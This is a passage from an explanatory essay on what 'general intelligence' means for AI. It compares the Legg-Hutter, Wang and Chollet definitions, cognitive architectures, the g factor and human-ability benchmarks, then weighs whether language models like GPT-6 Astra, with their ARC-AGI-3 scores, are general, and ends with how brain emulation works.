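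Intelligence cannot consist of learning efficiency alone. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) uses a similar measure, with energy in place of data, and points out that any system that has stopped learning scores zero, however much it can do. The paper therefore uses a separate measure for what a system has already learned. Legg and Hutter raise the related question of whether a young child, who learns quickly but makes many mistakes that an adult would avoid, is as intelligent as an adult. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) praises Chollet's definition but doubts that learning efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence. Chollet himself presents it as one useful definition among several.

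### Three systems, three rankings

Applying the definitions to the same systems shows how the definitions differ. Some of the entries below are inferences, since Wang and Chollet don't rate all three systems.

| System | Legg and Hutter | Wang | Chollet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Very low, because it can do only one complex task | Not intelligent, because it follows a fixed procedure and doesn't learn from experience | Close to zero, because its skill came from its makers' knowledge |
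| An adult human | Unknown, but below AIXI | The most intelligent of the three | High on the tasks that people can do |
| AIXI | The highest possible | Not intelligent, because it needs unlimited resources | Probably very high, because it would need little experience |

All three definitions rank Deep Blue at or near the bottom, which is some evidence that they describe the same thing. They differ most on AIXI. Legg and Hutter treat it as the ideal that real systems only approximate. Wang regards intelligence as a way of coping with limited time and knowledge, so a machine without those limits would not need it. Chollet's measure penalizes the use of data but not computation, so AIXI would score well if it could be built.

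For the human row, Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they suggest that some learning programs might have more universal intelligence than a person. A definition that allows this doesn't use the brain as its standard. Critics may reply that it therefore no longer measures what people wanted to build.

### From definitions to working designs

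Designers who have a definition of intelligence still need a way to build a system that meets it. Hutter and his students have tried to derive practical programs from the mathematics of AIXI. Wang based his program NARS on his own definition. Because its knowledge is always insufficient, NARS treats no belief as final and records how much evidence each one has. If nine of ten observed swans were white, it gives "swans are white" a frequency of 9/10 and a confidence of 10/11, either of which can change with new evidence. If ninety of a hundred were white, the frequency would be the same but the confidence would rise to 100/101.

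Other designers build cognitive architectures, fixed designs for memory, reasoning and learning that are meant to support all of a mind's abilities together. Sigma, by Paul Rosenbloom and colleagues, draws on more than thirty years of such work. Its designers want a few general mechanisms to produce everything from perception and movement to reasoning and emotion, and to run fast enough to control a robot. Sigma works in cycles, each corresponding to about 50 milliseconds of human thought.

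Suppose a robot running Sigma is heading to a kitchen and comes to a closed door. At the start of a cycle, the camera image enters a short-term store for perceptions. In the first phase, Sigma uses its long-term knowledge to infer that the object is probably a door, that the door is shut, and that the robot could open it or take another route. Sigma makes no choices and learns nothing in this phase. In the second phase, it selects an action, such as opening the door, and updates its working memory, its focus of attention and its long-term memory. If the door turns out to be locked, changes to long-term memory in later cycles can make the robot less likely to try it again. Complicated behaviour, such as planning a whole route, takes many cycles.

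Sigma borrows the timing of its cycle and its division into memories from the study of human thought, but it doesn't imitate neurons. This is typical of the field. Goertzel's 2014 survey describes designs that use explicit symbols, designs in which intelligence is supposed to emerge from simpler units, hybrids of the two, and "universalist" designs in the style of AIXI. According to Wang, few AI researchers have proposed copying a feature of human thought without explaining why a machine needs it. Serpico and Frixione (2018) report this view in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, but they also cite a survey in which many researchers expected neuroscience to help produce human-level AI, in some cases through whole brain emulation.

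One popular hybrid combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which follows explicit rules. Neural networks handle images, sound and ordinary text well, but they need a lot of data and their answers are hard to explain. Symbolic programs can reason from very little data and show each step, but someone has to supply the facts in a structured form. In a hybrid, a network might detect that a cup in a photograph is half off the edge of a table, and a symbolic program might then apply the rule that unsupported objects fall. Advocates hope such a system would learn from fewer examples, generalise better and be easier to understand.

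Wang points out that techniques for perception, learning and reasoning are hard to combine because researchers have developed them on different and sometimes incompatible assumptions. Goertzel's answer is what he calls cognitive synergy. In his designs, different learning processes share intermediate results so that one can help another that is stuck.

In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) noted a growing suspicion that logic-based AI would reach its potential within five years, thanks to hybrids of this sort. Those five years have passed, and the systems with the widest range of abilities are large language models, which are neural networks. Many of them now use symbolic tools in a loose way, since they write and run ordinary programs. No cognitive architecture comes close to their range. Designs that start from a definition of general intelligence have had modest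 results so far, so the case for them rests on the argument that they will do better in the end.

### Birds and aircraft

People who reject copying the brain often point out that aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Wang uses the comparison to separate two goals, "to fly" and "to fly as a bird". Both are reasonable, but an engineer who confuses them will throw out good designs because they don't look like birds.

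The comparison also suggests that copying the brain closely has drawbacks. Ishikawa (2025) argues in *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* that a faithful copy would inherit human biases and a small working memory, which there was little evolutionary pressure to improve.

But the history of flight only partly supports ignoring nature. The Wright brothers got the idea of steering by twisting the wings partly from watching birds, and they tested wing shapes in a small wind tunnel. They copied a principle of control from birds but not their feathers, which is closer to the Thousand Brains Project's approach than to AIXI.

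Aircraft engineers also have a theory of aerodynamics that applies to both birds and machines, so they know which features of a bird they can leave out. Goertzel admits that nobody has a comparable theory of general intelligence. Without one, it is hard to tell which parts of the brain a designer can leave out. This is the best argument for staying close to the brain. Language models weaken it, because their makers achieved great breadth through training and experiment without such a theory.

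The comparison also assumes that flying is comparable to intelligence. Anyone can see whether a machine is flying, but people disagree about whether a machine is generally intelligent. An airliner also can't do many of the other things a bird does, such as land on a branch, find food, heal a damaged wing or raise young. An engineer who wanted a machine to do all of that would have much more reason to study birds closely. So the comparison works well if general intelligence is one function, like flight, but less well if it is a large collection of abilities, like a bird's.

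### Are humans general at all?

Pennachin and Goertzel's remark that human intelligence is "not all that general" raises a further doubt about using the brain as a model for AGI. According to Chollet, reverse-engineering the brain might be the shortest route to AGI if there is a universal method of being intelligent and the brain uses it. But if human intelligence is a broad set of adaptations to human problems, the brain contains no such method.

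Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. He argues that humans do not meet this definition, because narrow systems have already learned things that no unaided person can, such as predicting from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. Human-level AI would share our limits, such as most people being unable to multiply 317 by 913 in their heads. He concludes that human-level AI falls short of AGI and that AGI is the same thing as superintelligence.

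Yampolskiy's argument is valid given his definition, but the definition is very demanding. No known agent can learn everything that every other agent can. Whether tools count also matters. People can't tell from a retina whether someone smokes, but they built a network that can. He excludes help from computers, although inventing tools is one of the main ways humans deal with new problems.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, takes a similar position. In a 2019 example that Yampolskiy quotes, he imagines cutting the optic nerve and reconnecting its million or so fibres in a random order. The brain would still receive the same information, but LeCun is sure that even an infant would never learn to see as well as other people do, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points. A network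 in which every unit receives every fibre would learn equally well in either order. However, it would have more difficulty learning ordinary images, because it lacks the brain's specialisation and must learn from the data that neighbouring points belong together.

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that our impression of being general is "simply an illusion". He complained that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which he said is highly specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, but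 argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

Much of this dispute is about what "general" means. LeCun is right that people learn some things easily and others hardly at all, and Hassabis doesn't deny it. Hassabis's standard is easy to meet in principle. An ordinary laptop can also compute anything computable with the right program and enough memory, and nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason. People seem general because of how much they can learn in a lifetime from limited experience, and neither man's definition measures that.

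LeCun has since proposed a replacement term. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* describes a paper he wrote with researchers at Columbia University, New York University and the startup Distyl. They argue that evolution made human intelligence highly specialised and that we can't see our own blind spots.

Chollet takes a more moderate position, which fits the evidence better. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Although human bodies evolved for the African savanna, people can swim across lakes and climb Mount Everest. They can't survive on Venus, so their physical abilities are general only in a limited sense. Similarly, people can do linear algebra, which was no use to their ancestors, though they are very bad at packing shapes in four dimensions. They are good at finding a short route through a small set of points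 on a map, but when psychologists ask for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

### The g factor

Psychologists have their own dispute about general intelligence. In the early twentieth century Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A statistical method called factor analysis can summarise these correlations in a single number for each person, the *g* factor, which accounts for about 40% of the differences in test scores.

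Serpico and Frixione distinguish psychometric *g* from neurocognitive *g*. Psychometric *g* is a statistical summary of the correlations between test scores, and most researchers accept it. Neurocognitive *g* would be a mechanism in the brain that causes those correlations. If it exists, it would be the first thing to find and copy for someone who wants to reproduce human intelligence. Researchers have linked IQ to factors such as working memory, processing speed and brain size, but many of these links are weak or fail to replicate.

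The correlations could also arise without a common mechanism. In the mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, mental abilities start out separate and help one another grow. For example, a child with a good memory learns words faster, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading gives the child more to reason about. By adulthood these abilities are correlated, and factor analysis yields a *g* factor, although no part of the brain produces it.

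This model shows that the correlations don't prove that a general mechanism exists, but it doesn't rule one out. Serpico and Frixione find the neurocognitive version doubtful and advise AGI researchers not to depend on it. They are also wary of designs with a single general-purpose mechanism, and they count Wang's among these. They do think IQ tests could help evaluate machines whose makers care only about human-level behaviour.

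### Human abilities as the template

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which is based on a century of mental testing and divides intelligence into broad abilities. They choose ten of these abilities, adapt human tests for each, and give each a tenth of the total score.

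| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
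| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models are old now, and newer ones may score quite differently. Still, the uneven results show a problem with using a human template. In people the abilities tend to go together, so an average is a fair summary. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a combination that would be very strange in an educated adult.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes that a general system should be adequate at everything, and that strength in one ability should not fully make up for weakness in another. The paper replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

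( (x₁ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10 )^(1/p)

Here x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten scores, each as a fraction of its maximum. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and smaller values of p penalise weaknesses more. When p is 0.5, GPT-5's score in the table falls from 57% to 49% and GPT-4's from 27% to 15%. As p approaches zero, both scores fall to zero, because each model has at least one ability at zero. Choosing p means deciding how much balance between abilities matters, which can't be determined for machines from the human data.

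*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that standardised tests make results repeatable but don't guarantee that a score means the same thing for an AI as for a person. A person who can repeat a long list of digits probably has a good working memory in general, but a computer can store digits without having any of the related abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by testing many specific abilities separately, so that a strength in one can't easily hide a weakness in another.

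Both Chollet and Hendrycks et al. base their choice of which abilities count on what humans can do, but neither requires a machine to do these things the way a human does. A machine could score 100% on Hendrycks et al.'s tests without containing anything like a neuron, while a perfect emulation of someone who had never learned calculus would score lower.

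## Can learning from data become general?

The language models that score well on tests of human abilities learn by the same basic method as a tumour detector, but a single model can draft a contract, translate Finnish, repair a computer program and explain a joke. Some researchers conclude that learning from data has already become general. Others think language models are narrow systems with one very large domain. Both groups accept that the models are broad, but they disagree about what happens when a problem is unlike anything in the training data.

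### How text prediction covers so many domains

Predicting text involves thousands of different tasks, because people write about nearly everything they do. A model predicts the next word of a chess commentary better if it can work out where the pieces are. It needs arithmetic to predict the total on an invoice, and some French to predict the second half of an English-French leaflet. The training program measures error the same way in every case, so engineers never have to list the domains.

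A language model gives a probability to a whole text of T words by multiplying its predictions for each word in turn:

P(w₁ … w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | all the earlier words)

The bar means "given". Translating an English sentence into French then amounts to finding a probable French sentence given the English one and a request for French. Answering a question, summarising a report and finishing a program all have the same form. A model that got every factor right could do any task that appears in writing about as well as the people who wrote the text, and it would also reproduce their mistakes.

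Rothschild regards this, like AlphaZero's training, as learning from labelled examples. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn dismissed learning in neural networks as a kind of statistical modelling, which they thought could never pick up the systematic rules behind human thought. Rothschild accepts their description of the method but thinks language models have shown it to be far more powerful than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed.

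Users can also define a new task inside the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains the example "3 → 9" and then asks for the result of 5. The rule might be to square the number, triple it or add six, which would give 25, 15 or 11. A second example, "4 → 16", fits only squaring, so a good model will now answer 25. Its weights stay exactly as they were. The examples are simply part of the text so far, and they change what is likely to come next. An ideal predictor would work as follows:

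P(answer | examples) = Σ P(task | examples) × P(answer | task), summed over all tasks

If the three rules start out equally likely, each still has a probability of one third after the first example, and squaring has a probability of one after the second. Real models only approximate this calculation. Under the formula, a task with zero probability before the examples still has zero probability after them. Training therefore has to give a task a nonzero probability, perhaps as a combination of simpler tasks, before a prompt can pick it out.

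A model trained only to predict text imitates what people have written, so developers train it further by rewarding it for solving problems. They give the model a mathematical problem, let it write many attempts, and have a program check each final answer. They then adjust the weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely. For software, they check the attempts with automatic tests. As in AlphaZero's self-play, the model produces its own examples and can find solutions that nobody has written down. The method works best where answers are easy to check. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, expected it to do best in such domains and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world (Marcus 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*).

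Most current models also work inside a harness, a program that passes their output to tools such as a calculator or a web browser and feeds back the results. A model in a harness can try something, see what happens and try again.

### Already general, or only very wide?

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that AGI had arrived. Their evidence was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas has since suggested that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Human brains don't seem to work this way, since some people with brain damage lose the ability to speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't cleanly separate language from reasoning, and that the things people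 can ask of them are open-ended.

A model that accepts open-ended requests differs substantially from a chess program, which cannot take a question about tax law. But the range of questions a model accepts doesn't show how well it answers them. If it answers well only where training data was plentiful, it has broad coverage but cannot go beyond what it learned.

Goertzel (2023) gave roughly this reply in *Generative AI vs. AGI*. He called language models "closed-scope" systems because, in his view, they can't carry what they have learned into contexts very different from those in their data. Their scope is some subset of the tasks that people have demonstrated on the internet, and users easily mistake it for generality because it is so much wider than any one person's knowledge. He pointed out that many of the tasks now on the internet are ones nobody had any idea how to do a hundred years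 ago. People invented them, whereas a model trained on the internet of a given year is tied to what people knew in that year.

Goertzel also admitted that nobody had had a principled argument that language models couldn't do what they were doing by 2023. Most researchers had guessed too low. His own forecast was also a guess. He found it "very intuitively clear" that no variation on the transformer, the network design behind these models, would reach the level of PhD research in complex reasoning.

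The two views differ on what should happen when a system is given inputs unlike its training data. A closed-scope system should fail badly, as a pneumonia detector can at a new hospital, while a general one should slow down and then learn. Such inputs are hard to find when the training data includes much of the internet.

### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, the foundation behind Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, tried to get past that edge by inventing new games. In ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in 16 colours and a list of legal actions. The player isn't told what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people can solve every game.

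The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system scores 100% if it finishes every level of every game without exceeding that level's median. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on games that ARC Prize keeps private was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. The score then rose sharply; ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for September, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives those for the newest models.

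| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning state |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |

In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories to fit the context window. OpenAI had pressed for these two settings in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

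The second harness gives the fairer comparison with people, because it lets Astra remember its own thinking, as the human players could, and gives it no information about the games. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, nevertheless takes the gap between the harnesses as a reason to discount the 99.9%. The detailed scores suggest that Astra's trouble was mostly with keeping notes. With OpenAI's reasoning effort set to low, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other. ARC Prize still reports both scores because it thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what is worth writing down.

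Astra was also efficient. In a run with its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a language model can only repeat what its training data contains. They are weaker evidence about performance outside the games, which have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, and so leave out much of what makes the real world difficult. ARC Prize calls Astra's performance meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

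### Four abilities that narrow systems lacked

In 2020 it was reasonable to say that AI systems lacked four abilities a general intelligence would need: learning a new domain without supervision, understanding it, reasoning from partial evidence to the best explanation, and being creative. In 2026 it is less clear that they lack any of these.

**Unsupervised learning.** Text prediction removed the need for people to label examples. A harder demand was that a system work out for itself which features matter in an unfamiliar environment. Astra does that in ARC-AGI-3, and much smaller systems can do it too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that is built on an open model and runs on a single graphics processor without internet access. It tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of rules it has confirmed, ideas it has ruled out and code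 it can reuse. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Nobody trained its weights on the test games, so everything it learned about them is in its files and its current context. It can therefore learn without supervision, but it lacks continual learning, because without those files it would have to work out the same game again in a new session.

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but engineers usually want a version they can measure. One proposal is that an agent understands something to the extent that it can predict it, explain it, use it to reach goals and recreate it. Astra did well by this standard. In one game it recorded the position of a rotating hub and the lengths of the parts attached to it, then listed which parts to extend and shorten, and in what order. In another trial, ARC Prize let it write and run code, and it in effect rebuilt a game set in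 a maze full of guards. It wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

Marcus had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and felt vindicated because Astra makes them. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, which the ARC-AGI-3 results can't show. They have no bearing on Searle's objection either.

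**Abductive reasoning** means inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence. In its logical form, a reasoner with background knowledge T and an observation O looks for a hypothesis E that is consistent with T and, together with T, implies O. Several hypotheses usually qualify, so the reasoner also needs a way to choose, such as preferring the simplest. For example, suppose a player presses a button and a red square disappears. The button may delete red squares, or it may have moved this one behind a wall. Pressing the button again beside a different wall would help the player decide between these explanations.

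Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema around this procedure. The language model first decides what the objects in a game are and then writes the game's rules as a program. Schema runs the program against the full record of the game so far, and the model revises its rules whenever the program's output doesn't match the record. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without Schema and 95.35% with it, and two Claude models together reached 99%. The models' weights didn't change, so they could already form and revise explanations, but they didn't organise the work well without a method supplied by people. Developers can study the public games while they build a harness, which makes hidden games a better test. Astra later got its results on hidden games without Schema, so newer models seem to need less of this help.

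**Creativity.** The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished between combining familiar ideas in new ways, exploring the possibilities within an accepted way of thinking, and changing the way of thinking itself. Language models have combined ideas since their early days. Mathematics provides the best evidence that they can also explore. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. The conjecture says that if no single link's removal would cut a network in two, some collection of loops passes along every link exactly twice. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, also proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859.

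No training text contained these proofs, so the models were not limited to what people knew when the models were trained. But mathematicians had stated both problems long before. Faisal reports that the organisers of ARC Prize say AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them, and that they are designing their next test around the invention of new ideas. It is still unclear whether a model can change a way of thinking in the sense Boden meant. Most people never do this, so it would be strange to require it of a model meant to match an ordinary person.

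### Goertzel's list of weaknesses, three years later

In the same 2023 paper, Goertzel went through the weaknesses of language models and argued that several came from their basic design and would require radical changes to fix.

| Weakness | Evidence in 2023 | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making things up | ChatGPT recommended five works on the mathematics of lists, and none of them existed | The games and proofs don't test for it |
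| Poor models of the world | A network learned the Othello board from lists of moves, but models of real situations were patchy | Astra builds accurate models of unfamiliar games |
| Poor grasp of other minds | GPT-4 got 60% on one set of questions about people's beliefs and the facts | Models often pass as human in short chats, which is indirect evidence |
| Weak multi-step reasoning | No model got more than 36% on a set of university science problems | Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and models help prove famous conjectures |
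| Banality | Poems and tourist advertisements full of clichés | Goertzel still finds no creative spark |
| Lack of autonomy | AutoGPT, a simple loop that had GPT-4 plan and carry out steps | Models carry out long computer tasks, but people still set the goals |
| Limits on computation | Transformers can't handle nested structures of unlimited depth without more layers | Notes and code let a model take extra steps |

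Goertzel's forecast about reasoning was his boldest, and it failed. In 2023 he had good examples of poor reasoning. GPT-4 began one school-level question with a sound method and then concluded that the greatest common divisor of some number and 18 was 5, although 5 doesn't divide 18. Goertzel argued that errors like this multiply through a long argument. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a fifty-step argument is right only 8% of the time. At 99.9%, it is right 95% of the time, but a thousand-step argument still fails more often than not.

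The calculation assumes that nobody checks the steps. If the model or a separate program catches a mistake and the model tries again, the errors no longer multiply in this way. Goertzel himself reported an early example, a technique that raised GPT-4's score on a set of mathematics problems from 54% to 84% by having it write code to verify its answers. He expected such techniques to help in practical applications but not to reach the level of real scientific work. He could still argue that today's best systems fall outside his criticism, because he had excluded later designs with radically new components. As Marcus complains, OpenAI has disclosed little about how Astra works, so outsiders can't tell how far this defence applies to it.

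Success at proofs is little evidence of whether a system fabricates elsewhere, because a checker rejects false proofs before anyone relies on them, and most other requests have no such checker. Goertzel attributed fabrication to training that rewards plausible continuations, whether true or false. He thought partial fixes were possible within the existing design, but that a thorough one would need a system that compares its hypotheses with reality at a more basic level.

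He also had two complaints about autonomy. The first was that early agents were crude, but they have since improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, with about 40 minutes of work per task. The second was that people's goals grow out of their lives and shift over time, while a language model has only the goals its users give it. Better scores don't address this second complaint. But an assistant that faithfully pursued other people's goals in every domain would still count as general by most definitions, and many people would prefer it to one with goals of its own.

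Goertzel told Musser in September that he had been using Astra and that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. That may be true of his own work, but the proofs make it hard to believe of the best models in general. Banality is the item on his list with the least evidence for or against it, because nothing can check a poem the way a proof checker checks a proof.

Scores are lower on less tidy tasks than on games and mathematics. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A person who could solve nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier would probably not struggle so much with ordinary computer work. Marcus expected this pattern if much of the progress comes from reliable checking rather than a general ability to learn. But the models aren't necessarily limited to text. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the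 Intelligence Index* (2026) includes an early version of a test of how well language models can plan and act in the physical world. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75, and the firm is already adding harder tasks.

### "AGI has arrived"

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later see this model as the moment AGI was created. A few days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so both men had an interest in the claim.

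The AGI Society, a researchers' organisation with its own conference and journal, examined the claims a week after the release. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It adds that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, so it compares Astra's results with many of the tests that researchers have proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, a test of whether a robot can make coffee, and a list of ten tasks by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Nobody had tested Astra on several of the abilities in these proposals, and the evidence for the imitation game came from earlier GPT models.

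The Society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the release, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An unreleased model stronger than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The warning is sound because generality is a property of a single system, so a company that owned a chess program, a tumour detector and a weather model would not own an AGI.

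Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes two Australian critics. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such gaps count only against a claim that Astra matches every human ability. An eight-year-old can also do things that a chess grandmaster can't. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's definitions. Its charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", and she asked why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence.

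OpenAI's definition describes something measurable, but none of Astra's published scores compares it with human workers across most paid jobs. Under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's broader view, AGI arrived years before Astra, so the release could not have been the turning point. ARC Prize's stricter standard defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and Astra has shown this only for one family of games. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an irrelevant one for marketing. Brockman's and Huang's statements are evidence of how good Astra seemed to people with strong reasons to like it, but they don't help decide whether it is general.

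### How to tell breadth from a very wide domain

The usual way to check for generalisation is to hide some of the test tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the ARC Prize Foundation counts top scores only on tasks it keeps wholly or partly private, which reduces the risk that developers have tuned their systems to the answers or that the answers have leaked into training data. This works well against memorisation, but it can't rule out that developers have tailored their systems to this kind of puzzle, because the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones.

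On the earlier test, ARC-AGI-2, the winning score in the annual contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Faisal also reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, got 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A network that small is far from a general intelligence, so a system that may know little except puzzles can earn a third of the marks. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 could rise in the same way, without general intelligence, as developers prepare for it. Frieder's system learned each game's rules without training on the test games, but some submitted versions used weights that had gone through extra reinforcement learning, so earlier practice may have helped.

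A stricter experiment would withhold a whole domain from training. Engineers could remove every trace of chess from a language model's data, train the model on the rest, and then give it the rules and let it practise. They would also train a network of the same design on chess, starting from random weights. Let n₀ be the number of games this fresh network needs to reach a certain standard, and n₁ the number the language model needs. The ratio n₀/n₁ measures how much the model's other knowledge helps. If the fresh network needs a million games and the language model a thousand, the ratio is 1,000. A ratio near 1 would mean that the model's other knowledge did not help it learn chess.

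One such result would not be enough, because a model trained without chess might still know draughts and shogi. The engineers could repeat the experiment, removing first chess, then all board games, and then every kind of game and puzzle. The ratio should drop towards 1 soon after the neighbouring domains are removed if language models are closed-scope systems, but fall slowly if they have learned something more general about how to learn. Both sides could state their predictions in advance, which they have never been able to do in the dispute over the word "AGI".

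The experiment has serious practical problems. Chess appears in novels, news reports and metaphors about politics, and a filter would miss some of it. Each gap also requires training a new model from scratch, which is extremely expensive at the scale of Astra. Small models are affordable, but they may lack the ability the experiment is meant to find. Comparing models with people would also need care, since every adult who learns chess already has some experience of games, rivals and rules.

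Goertzel's remark about the last hundred years suggests leaving a gap in the training data by date instead of by subject. Engineers could train a model only on text from before a certain year and test whether it can work out things that people discovered later. Any success would be impressive if no later text had slipped in. Failure would be harder to interpret, because very few of the people alive in 1900 could have arrived at relativity, and nobody thinks the rest lacked general intelligence. A fairer test of ordinary generality would use things that most people of the time learned easily once they appeared, such as a new card game or how to use a new machine, and would give the model the same instructions and amount of practice.

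## Would a copied brain do what the brain does?

A close enough copy of a human brain would have any human ability that language models turn out to lack, but nobody knows how close the copy must be. Researchers can now begin to find out, because they have mapped the complete wiring of a few very small brains and run programs based on the maps.

### From a living animal to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation much as Rapaport does, but adds that an emulation reproduces the brain's internal causes only down to some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up a memory. An emulation of the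 writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

Emulation starts while the animal is alive. Researchers record the activity of its neurons, often with calcium imaging, in which a protein inside each cell glows more brightly when the cell is active. After the animal's death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices that are often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the pictures and follows each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, which modellers can write as a table A, where the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i.

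A table of connections does nothing until each neuron has a rule for responding to its inputs. The most common rule is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, a standard version of the threshold neuron used in spiking networks:

τ × dv/dt = −(v − v₀) + I

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage, and I is the combined input from other neurons. The constant τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest when the input stops. When the neuron fires, v drops, and the voltage of every neuron it connects to rises or falls slightly.

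Finally, the modellers connect the network to a simulated body. What the body touches or sees drives the sensory neurons, the motor neurons move the body, and the movement changes what the body senses next. The modellers then compare the model's activity and behaviour with those of the living animal. A mismatch means they have left something out or chosen a wrong rule.

Nobody has carried out the whole procedure to a high standard on any animal. In particular, no team has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual neurons.

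### Levels of detail

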